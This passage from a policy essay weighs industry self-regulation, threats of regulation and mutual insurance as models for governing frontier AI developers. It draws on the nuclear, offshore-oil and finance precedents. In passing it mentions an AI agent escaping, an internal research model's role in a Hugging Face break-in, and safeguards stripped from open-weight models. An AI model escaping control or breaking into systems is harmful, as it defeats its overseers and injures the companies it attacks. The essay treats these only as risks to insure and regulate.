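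Douglas's shotgun is closer to what political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, the effect on an industry of a believable threat that the state will act if the industry does not. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) starts from the observation that governments increasingly rely on companies' expertise in technically complex areas. Self-regulation under such a threat doesn't require the government to approve anything, but the industry can relax once the threat fades.

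### When a threat is strong enough

Suppose that a law would cost an industry L, and that the chance of the law passing is p if the industry does nothing. Self-regulation costs s and would prevent the law. The industry then prefers to regulate itself when

s < p × L

Suppose a law would cost the industry 100 and self-regulation would cost it 20. If the chance of a law is 30 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of 30, so self-regulation is cheaper. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected cost is 10, so doing nothing is cheaper. The break-even point is a 20 percent chance of a law.

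The condition leaves out lobbying, which may be cheaper than either choice. If the industry could reduce the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.1 by spending 5 on lobbying, its expected cost would be 5 + 10 = 15, less than the 20 it would spend on self-regulation.

Even when self-regulation benefits the industry as a whole, it may not be in each firm's interest. For example, self-regulation might cost each of six developers 20, and a law might cost each of them 100. If all six take part, there is no chance of a law, and each firm that drops out raises the chance by 5 percentage points. A firm that drops out saves 20 and adds only 5 to its expected costs. But if all six drop out, the chance of a law is 30 percent, and each firm's expected cost is 30 instead of the 20 it would have borne if everyone had taken part.

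A firm has a reason to stay in a self-regulatory scheme if its departure alone would bring back the threat of government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) shows this in a model where companies can clean up voluntarily before consumers decide whether to campaign for a law. Companies that can't coordinate may still do enough to prevent a campaign, but in a narrower range of cases than companies that can. In the model, a stronger threat can also backfire. If campaigning becomes so easy that companies would have to do a great deal to prevent it, they may give up on voluntary measures and fight over the law.

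Maxwell and colleagues' model assumes that a voluntary cleanup is binding, for example because the company has built it into its factories. That assumption is too generous for AI, because a developer can drop a promise to test its models without rebuilding anything. Anthropic dropped its safety guarantee in 2026.

### What companies do under threat

To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals that they describe as unregulated at the time. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. They couldn't measure the threat of a state law directly, so they used the share of each state's population that belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. States where that share was higher had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. This remained their main empirical result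 when the paper was published in 2000.

Pollution might itself affect how many people join environmental groups, so the researchers estimated membership from other state characteristics, such as education and voting. This helps but doesn't isolate the effect of a threatened law, because environmental groups can also embarrass or sue companies, and educated states may attract cleaner factories.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues think the program may have signaled that rules were coming. But the program also offered favorable publicity and some technical help, and critics accused the agency of overstating the program's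 results.

Héritier and Eckert's cases come from the European plastics and paper industries. Around 2000, while the European Commission was considering new rules for PVC, makers of the plastic promised to recycle more waste and phase out some hazardous additives. The paper industry also adopted a recycling target. These cases show how a threat can lead to a promise, but because both industries acted, they don't show how often industries ignore such threats. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) points out that companies and governments often make voluntary environmental agreements even without a strong threat.

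Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to audit themselves and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were also less likely to keep it.

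This result complicates the formula. A large p × L may get a company to sign up, but a company that signs only to make a threat go away has little reason to do more afterward. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky concludes that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than "their shaking fists", and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide extra surveillance. Short and Toffel still don't think self-regulation can replace ordinary enforcement, since being watched would matter little to companies if it never led to consequences.

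### The NRC behind INPO

The NRC has inspectors at every US nuclear plant and can order any of them to shut down. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and tells it about serious problems at particular plants, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A chief executive who ignores a problem that INPO raises therefore risks hearing about it from the NRC.

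A threat of regulation can work for years without the government carrying it out, as the training of nuclear plant staff shows. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements. The NRC held off on binding rules because the utilities were already building a training program that INPO would accredit. If that program had failed, the NRC could have written its own rules, so the utilities had reason to make it work. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required something binding. The NRC issued a rule in 1993 but still relies heavily on INPO's accreditation.

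Peach Bottom got a grade of 5 from INPO in January 1986 and ran for another 14 months, until the NRC heard about operators sleeping on shift. The oil spill commission therefore gave INPO slightly too much credit when it wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown.

The commission wanted to copy INPO, but it insisted that an industry body could only supplement government regulation. It had a good example of what happens when a voluntary plan takes the place of regulation. After political opposition blocked federal and state rules on toxic coal ash, the electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

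### An INPO for oil

The oil industry had already used a voluntary standard to put off a binding rule. In 1991 the federal offshore regulator started work on a rule that would make every company run a safety management program. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association and main lobbyist, asked the regulator to wait while API wrote its own standard, which it published as guidance in 1993. When the regulator tried again in 2006 and 2009, API argued that the program should stay voluntary because the industry had an admirable safety record, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023).

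On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A survey a few weeks earlier had found that 46 percent of the crew members questioned thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Visiting inspectors can discover this kind of problem by talking to staff in private, but a check of the paperwork would miss it.

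The commission saw good reasons to think INPO's approach could work for oil. One company's accident had hurt the whole industry, and the industry could easily afford a safety institute. Government inspectors were unlikely ever to match the companies' expertise. The government also had unusual leverage, because the oil under federal waters belongs to the public. It could refuse to lease drilling sites to any company that didn't join the institute.

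The commission also recognized that oil companies were harder to organize than utilities. They varied more in size, competed with one another and worried that inspectors would see proprietary technology. Drilling rigs, unlike nuclear plants, also move between sites with different geology. The commission therefore suggested starting with the riskiest wells. Staff inspectors would work with experts on loan from other companies, who would have to protect trade secrets. Each company would report its audit scores to its board and insurers.

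The commission insisted that API should not run the new institute. API worked by consensus among its members and had a long record of opposing safety regulation. In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety anyway, as one of its own units.

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent body** | None; has its own board of utility executives | API, which approves the Center's board, charter and annual plans |
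| **Members** | Every US utility with a nuclear plant | 18 companies in March 2021 |
| **Inspections** | INPO's staff and employees on loan from other utilities | Outside audit firms, which the Center accredits |
| **Pressure on weak performers** | Grades shown to all the chief executives | Federal rules require audits; API can't expel a company from the Gulf |
| **Lobbying by the parent body** | None | API is the industry's main lobbyist |

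The Center's most useful work has been on audits. In October 2010 the government made safety management programs compulsory, using API's 1993 standard as the core of the rule. At first, companies could audit their own programs, but their methods varied so much that the regulator often couldn't tell whether a program worked. In 2012 the Center began to accredit audit firms and publish common instructions for them. The following year, the regulator required independent auditors and gave the Center a formal role in the system.

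In March 2021, only 11 of the about 60 companies that operated wells in federal waters belonged to the Center, along with three of the 17 companies that supplied drilling rigs. API requires its own offshore members to join, but other companies can stay out. Charlie Williams, the Center's director, said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* that its members accounted for a significant share of offshore spending and working hours, and that everyone could use its tools. That is a fair defense of the Center as a source of advice, but companies that use its tools without joining don't agree to let anyone judge them.

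Williams was replying to the National Academies' 2016 report *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, which repeated the call for an independent safety body that did no lobbying and suggested separating the Center from API. Delimatsis and colleagues found API still in control several years later. They conclude that API had more influence after the disaster than before it, because it now helped supervise the rules as well as write them.

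It is hard to say whether the Center has prevented accidents. The Gulf had no other blowout on that scale in the next decade, but big blowouts are rare, and the government had also reorganized its regulator and tightened its rules.

The Center probably turned out so much weaker than INPO because the government never made independence a condition. It didn't tie leases to membership, and it accepted the Center's help with audits while API was still in charge. Once the regulator had accepted a less strict body, the industry had no reason to fund a stricter one. Differences between oil and nuclear power explain only part of the Center's weakness, since API could have accepted an independent body without solving any problem of geology or trade secrets. SAFA's founders could make the same calculation as the oil industry, since the White House asked them to agree on standards but did not publicly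 set minimum requirements for those standards.

### The threat to AI developers in December 2026

For now, the threat of a new federal law is weak. The draft executive order for a government-backed regulator stalled in the summer, and the president said at the September signing of the White House Accord that AI companies should police themselves.

Federal review of advanced AI models before release is still not compulsory, and Congress has not passed a law requiring it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would stop a developer from releasing an advanced model unless it took part in an Energy Department testing program.

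The threat also works poorly because companies disagree about how much a law would hurt them. OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would override state rules, so the right law might hurt OpenAI little or even help it. Companies that expect a law to hurt them a lot can lobby against it instead of regulating themselves. Zuckerberg and Huang helped lower p in the formula for every company when they opposed the government-backed regulator, and neither of their companies had to join a standards body.

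The federal government can still act without a new law, as it did in June when it intervened over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Developers have good reason to fear more interventions. But a threat changes companies' behavior only if they know how to avoid it, and nobody has promised that following SAFA's standards will protect a developer from intervention.

California's SB 53 is more predictable and comes close to enforced self-regulation. A large frontier developer must write and publish its own safety framework, and the state attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework. Unlike the regulator in Ayres and Braithwaite's design, the state doesn't approve the framework first, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas FINRA fined two Robinhood firms a combined $26 million in 2025.

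The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act gives the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a maximum fine based on that year would be about $10.5 billion.

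The possibility of a fine that large is enough to get a chief executive's attention, even if the Commission may never impose one. But the European law already exists, so founding SAFA can't prevent it. The law gives developers a reason to comply with it, but they have a reason to build SAFA only if the same tests and audits would also satisfy the Commission. A developer could also keep a risky model out of Europe and release it elsewhere.

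SAFA is therefore not a simple case of companies regulating themselves to escape a law. Its founders may be anticipating that a serious accident could suddenly make a harsh law more likely. They also somewhat fear the technology and unpredictable interventions. These motives may be enough to start a standards body, but are probably too weak to make a company accept an expensive delay to its best model.

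Congress could create a stronger threat without designing a complete regulator. It could pass a licensing law that takes effect on a fixed date unless the industry has an independent body with outside audits, compulsory incident reports and real penalties. Congress did something similar in 1984, when it passed bans on dumping certain hazardous wastes that would take effect if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines for writing rules. Companies could still lobby, but they would have to persuade Congress to repeal a law, not merely to do nothing.

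Short and Toffel's results suggest that the law should also fund surveillance from the start. If CAISI had a right to inspect developers' internal tests, it could check whether developers kept their promises after the deadline passed and the threat was gone.

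## Mutual insurance tied to peer ratings

A nuclear plant with a poor INPO grade pays more for insurance, so the insurer, like the NRC, makes the grades matter. US utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers, which pay for one another's losses. NEIL covers what an accident costs the plant's owner, including property damage, decontamination and interruptions to power production. People who live near the plant would claim under a separate liability system.

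### From the grade to the budget

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that NEIL charged lower premiums to plants with top INPO grades. At the time, NEIL could see the grades at INPO's office at least once a year but did not get copies. INPO now gives NEIL its evaluation reports. The utility pays the premium, so a chief executive who neglects INPO's findings also has to justify a higher insurance bill.

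The size of the discount is not public, but a contract in the NRC's files gives a rough idea of the scale. Under Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2006), the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, paid $1,963,000 for a year of primary property cover. Even a 50 percent discount would have saved it less than $1 million, about what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a day if electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour. The plant may have had other NEIL policies, so the total saving could have been larger. Even so, the discount alone doesn't seem large enough to justify the commission's statement that utilities have "a tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations.

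NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight, though none had left by 2011. The commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss dropping such a utility. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only NEIL currently provides it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose its insurance and then breach the NRC's rules, which makes membership close to compulsory even though it is legally voluntary.

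NEIL's members also have a direct stake in one another's plants. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, according to the insurance rating agency AM Best. NEIL has never done this, but members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral so that they could pay. NEIL also has its own engineers, who work with members to prevent losses, so it doesn't depend entirely on INPO's judgment.

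Although NEIL is a mutual, it reinsures some of its property risks with American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurance companies. Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd* puts NEIL's total assets at $5.32 billion, about five times the minimum cover for a single site.

### Paying for an accident at someone else's plant

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers claims from the public and caps the industry's liability for an accident. Each reactor owner buys a first layer of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers. If claims from an accident exceed that layer, the Act requires every reactor owner in the country to pay a "retrospective premium".

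| | NEIL's property insurance | Price-Anderson, first layer | Price-Anderson, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays for** | The owner's own losses | Injuries, property damage and evacuation costs among the public | The same claims above $500 million |
| **Who provides it** | A mutual that the utilities own | A pool of commercial insurers | All reactor owners |
| **Amount** | At least $1.06 billion per site | $500 million per site | Up to about $158 million per reactor |
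| **What owners pay** | An annual premium, and up to ten times as much after heavy losses | An annual premium, on average about $1.5 million per site in 2025 | Nothing until an accident at any plant |

With 95 reactors in the scheme, the Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates the total as follows:

95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion

$15.0 billion + $500 million = $15.5 billion

A surcharge of up to 5 percent can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion. If that money ran out, Congress would have to consider further relief.

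Suppose an accident led to $5 billion in claims. The first layer would pay $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors would split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $474 million, even if all ten had perfect records. Owners would pay in annual installments, according to the American Nuclear Society.

An owner can't reduce its share by running its own plants well. It pays less only if the whole industry has fewer accidents, which gives it a reason to want INPO to be strict with other owners. The expected yearly cost is modest, though. If the chance of an accident that used up the whole pool were 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected cost would be $158,000 per reactor, compared with an average liability premium of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. The fear that one accident could close every plant is probably a stronger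 reason to want strict oversight.

The Three Mile Island accident drew on only the first layer of insurance. Insurers advanced money for living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available.

### Does the cap weaken care?

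If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, insurers and reactor owners would pay about $16 billion, and the victims would depend on Congress for the rest. Critics call this a subsidy, because the industry pays no premium for the other $84 billion of risk. They also argue that a company has less reason to prevent an accident if it won't bear the full cost. Horst's *The Economics of Nuclear Power* models this implicit subsidy and corrects earlier work on its size and effects. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, proposes leaving insurance and safety to market conditions.

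Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, answers the objection to liability caps in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which applies the nuclear precedent to AI. Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay. A utility with $5 billion in assets couldn't pay $100 billion in damages, even if the law set no cap. Trout would therefore set the cap well above what the company could pay by itself and require insurance, so that victims would get more than they would from a bankrupt company.

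This reply is good for most utilities but weaker for a company as rich as Google's parent, Alphabet. Trout suggests that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion wouldn't make AI developers more careful and would only lead them to do less. But Alphabet might be able to pay more than $200 billion, so the cap could relieve it of a real cost. People who think AI development is moving too fast would also see doing less as a benefit.

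Nuclear operators had less to gain from taking risks than AI developers do. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, note that government regulation of plants' revenues limited their possible profit. An AI developer that releases a powerful model before its rivals could make a fortune, so a cap on its losses is more likely to encourage it to take risks.

### Insurers are leaving AI out

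Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. Insurers are now excluding AI too, but no similar system replaces the lost cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the number of state filing records for such exclusions rose from zero to 4,078 within a year, with 2,369 already in force.

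The broadest form removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, called the ISO forms the "spark" for a boom in exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

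Some companies see an opportunity in this gap. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, *Insurance Business*, 2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor its customers' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. But Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, thinks insurers are still removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. In the same article, Kenneally said that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If so, insurers can't simply reuse the checklists they developed for hacking.

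Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI. The companies that build frontier models face much larger losses. In October 2026, before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also said that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

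### Could developers insure one another?

Trout suggests that AI developers could insure themselves through a mutual, as nuclear utilities do through NEIL. NEIL works because the utilities' losses are insurable, their plants are similar, they trust INPO's grades and they have to buy the insurance. AI developers don't fully meet any of these four conditions.

An insurer needs a rough idea of how often a loss will happen and how large it could be. The cost of cleaning up after an agent breaks into another company's systems may soon be predictable enough to insure, but catastrophes are harder to predict. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and developers may not agree on what counts as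 an "AI incident".

AI developers also differ from one another more than nuclear plants do. Alphabet could absorb a loss that would ruin a younger company. A developer of open-weight models can't withdraw a dangerous model after people have downloaded it, and a developer that keeps control of its models wouldn't want to share that risk on equal terms.

A mutual could charge riskier members more if it had a grade that everyone trusted, but AI developers have no accepted safety indicators. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. It took about 20 years to mature, and insurers were never able to verify their customers' security well enough to make them improve it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's reporting system. Trout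 is more optimistic, because insurers would have to pool their money to cover catastrophes. The pool would have no competitors to benefit for free from the inspections and safety research it paid for.

Six members are very few for an insurance pool. If each had a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 billion loss, a fair premium would be $100 million per member. The pool would collect $600 million a year and need almost 17 years to save enough for one loss. With 95 members, it would collect $9.5 billion a year.

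Several members could also have losses at the same time. Reactors hundreds of miles apart rarely fail on the same day, but a way around one model's safeguards may work on other companies' models. A single faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once.

Retrospective premiums would avoid the long wait to build up savings, but they would have to be enormous. Six developers paying the nuclear maximum of $158 million each would raise $948 million. That is less than the $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic alone agreed to, which its insurance didn't fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Raising $200 billion would take about $33 billion from each developer. If the developer responsible went bankrupt, the other five would owe $40 billion each, and some of them might fail too.

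Governments would have to cover anything larger. Under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states together. Trout also expects governments to support insurers against the largest AI losses. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic has told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No payout could compensate for human extinction, so insurance could help only by making developers more careful.

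### What would make developers buy it

Developers have little reason to join a mutual now. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it can pay for ordinary incidents itself. A discount like NEIL's wouldn't affect its decisions, because in the first half of 2026 it earned about as much revenue every half hour as the South Texas plant paid for a year of property insurance.

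The law would have to make catastrophes more expensive for developers. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim generally has to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm. Trout proposes strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and the developer alone would be liable, even if another company was using the model. This would simplify claims, though the company using the model would have less reason to be careful.

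Strict liability alone might not create demand for insurance. A rich developer could rely on its own money, and a poorer one could go uninsured, counting on never having to pay more than it owned. Trout would therefore make insurance compulsory. The companies furthest ahead in AI development may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for some of it in advance.

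Congress would have trouble getting AI developers to accept the bargain it offered the nuclear industry. In the 1950s, companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on their liability. AI developers are already investing heavily without one, so they have no obvious reason to accept strict liability in exchange for a cap. Congress would probably have to impose strict liability first. It could then reserve the cap for developers that belonged to a body that independently inspected and graded its members, which would recreate the link between NEIL and INPO.

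A smaller mutual wouldn't need a new liability law. Like NEIL, it could cover its members' own losses, such as the cost of investigating an escaped agent or withdrawing a faulty model. SAFA could make outside audits a condition of cover. The richest developers wouldn't need the payouts, but the claims would give them shared data on how often these failures happen and how much they cost. Any larger scheme would need that data to set premiums.

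## Firms that stay outside

A developer that stayed out of SAFA, or out of a mutual insurer attached to it, could free-ride on the members' precautions.

Suppose that six equal developers can each adopt a safety rule, such as a month of outside testing before every release. Adopting the rule costs a developer 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to each of the six, including itself. If s developers adopt it, each adopter gets 3s − 10 and each outsider gets 3s:

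| Developers that adopt the rule | Each adopter gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | |

If all six adopt the rule, each gets 8. A developer that then drops it gets 15, because the other five are still taking precautions. The gain of 7 is the cost it saves minus the benefit it got from its own precautions. The gain is always 7 as long as the others keep taking precautions, so only a penalty above 7 would keep every developer from dropping the rule.

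Without a penalty, a group of four can still hold together, with each member getting 2. If one left, the other three would lose 1 each by keeping the rule, so they would drop it too, and the developer that left would get 0 instead of 2. A group of five or six lacks this deterrent, because the remaining members would still gain by keeping the rule after one left. The two developers outside a group of four get 12 each, six times as much as a member, so every developer would prefer that others form the group.

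### Why stable groups tend to be small

Economists call a group stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The definition comes from research on cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a cartel that cuts its output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they earn more than the members. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". It proves that a stable cartel always exists if the number of identical firms is finite, because a firm's exit can lower the price enough to reduce that firm's own profit. But the stable cartel may be small. In one example, it has three members in any industry with at least four firms.

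*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no outside party can enforce and concludes that they can do little. A paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, illustrates Barrett's model with ten identical countries. A treaty among three of them is stable and raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Other versions of the model allow larger treaties, but when there are many countries, most will sign only if cooperation would gain them very little.

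SAFA's membership will therefore be a poor measure of its success. If the rule in the example cost only 2, every developer would adopt it even if the others didn't, and a body that required it could enroll them all without changing what any of them did. Six companies signed the White House Accord, which has no enforcement.

McEvoy's *Not It* tests a model like the six-developer example, in which the size of the stable group is cost divided by benefit, rounded up to a whole number (10 ÷ 3 in the example, so four). The subjects were students in groups of ten, who could see one another's decisions as they made them. When a project needed three members, enough students joined in 96 percent of trials. When it needed six, enough joined in only 62 percent, and most of the first to decide opted out, which left the cost to the others. Meta's early opposition to a standards body puts similar pressure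 on developers that haven't decided, whatever Meta's reasons.

The students in McEvoy's experiment paid nothing if too few people joined. SAFA could protect its members in the same way with a rule that binds them only after, say, four of the six leading developers have signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar condition, based on the number of countries that ratified it and their share of emissions.

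These models are simplified and mostly assume that the players are identical, know one another's costs, choose once and can form only one group. In the example, three developers would lose money, yet SAFA has three founders. The founders may value safety more than the other developers do, or they may expect more members or rules that cost little to follow. A second body could compete with SAFA. VoxEU reports that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements if there are many players, but with six developers, some might choose whichever body required less of them.

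The example also assumes that each developer's precautions help equally, which may be wrong for catastrophes. If one careless developer could cause a disaster, the rule might be worthless unless all six adopted it. A developer that believed in the danger would then have no reason to leave, since it would lose the benefit too, but one that didn't could ruin the arrangement for everyone. Because developers compete, an outsider could also win customers while the members were testing, so the temptation to leave would be greater than 7.

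### How the older bodies dealt with outsiders

A fine on members can't stop free riding if a developer can avoid the fine by not joining. INPO, NERC and FINRA all benefit from costs or duties that apply even to companies that would rather stay out.

A utility that left INPO could lose its insurance from NEIL. NERC registers companies that own, operate or use the grid, and it can do so even if they haven't applied. Brokers could legally stay out of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, for more than 40 years. But a 1938 law let the NASD stop its members from giving outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so outsiders paid the same prices as the public. The SEC later regulated the remaining outsiders directly, until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

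The firms that each body oversees also can't easily escape oversight. A reactor can't move to another country, a power plant has to connect to the grid, and a broker needs permission to deal with the public. An AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that someone can copy in hours and run abroad. Data centers are AI's closest equivalent to a physical plant, which is why several proposals rely on them.

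### Who might stay outside SAFA

**Meta.** SAFA's founders don't expect Meta to be in the first round of evaluations, but 李 reports that SAFA's standards could cover it later if its models became capable enough. According to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. The argument has some force, but a company can train its next model while testers examine the finished one, so it would lose a month of sales without necessarily setting its research back a month.

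**SpaceXAI.** It is unclear whether Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI, would join SAFA. Fortune (2026) reported that in May, Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks led a last-minute push against an executive order on voluntary vetting that Anthropic and OpenAI favored. In July, Musk praised Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body. In August, Sacks said that Musk supported a voluntary body like the one that rates films.

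Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, objects to the leading American developers writing the rules, but he does not oppose common standards. In June he said that leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit had largely agreed that democratic countries should coordinate on them (Fortune, 2026).

**Chinese developers.** The best open-weight models are now Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the average gap at about three months in October 2025. So even if SAFA's members kept a dangerous ability behind safeguards, a model with the same ability could soon be free to download. SAFA's rules would still give people time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the new models could attack.

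**Users of open-weight models.** A company or an individual can download a model, remove its safeguards by training it further and run it without telling anyone. There may be thousands of such users, so SAFA couldn't realistically sign them all up.

**Models for internal use.** A developer can join SAFA and still have models outside the rules, because a rule about testing before release doesn't cover models it never releases. OpenAI attributed most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in to an internal research model, so this gap is at least as urgent as Meta's absence.

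### Deciding who has to join

Thomas would make membership compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Only a handful of models on the market in July 2026 passed that threshold. Because the threshold is based on training, it would also cover a model that a company had not released.

But the threshold is a rough guide to what a model can do. A common estimate of the computing needed for the main stage of training is:

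operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold. To reach the threshold with the same amount of text, it would have to use about 1.1 trillion parameters per token. As training methods improve, more small models will be able to do dangerous things. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing.

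Thomas acknowledges this weakness and wants a capability test to eventually replace the threshold. The supervising agency would control the change, because existing members might set the new line in their own interest, either low to burden small rivals or high to keep them from voting. SAFA already has this problem, since its founders plan to write the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation, and no agency could correct them.

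Thomas would also let the government designate companies case by case, to catch any that had clearly arranged their business to avoid the rules. This resembles NERC's power to register a company that hasn't applied. But NERC can see who is connected to the grid, while a small AI developer may attract attention only after it publishes a model. If the weights are open, designating the developer then won't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Unless the law prevented it, a company could also keep releasing models while it challenged its designation in court.

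### Hosts and a registry of open models

Film ratings, the example Sacks prefers, are voluntary for studios, but many cinemas are reluctant to show unrated films. Cloud companies could play a similar role in AI. Under Thomas's plan, a law would forbid cloud hosts, resellers and companies that deploy AI from offering a foreign closed model unless the SRO had certified the version available in the US. The foreign developer wouldn't have to cooperate with an American inspector, but it would lose business customers if it refused.

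Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get a foreign model, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. That may be true of everyday failures such as faulty agents. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because people who want help with those have the strongest reason to avoid a law-abiding host. Hosts could still stop some attackers, because the largest models need expensive hardware that a small group would probably have to rent. But smaller models can run on equipment a group could buy, and hosts in other countries may not screen their customers.

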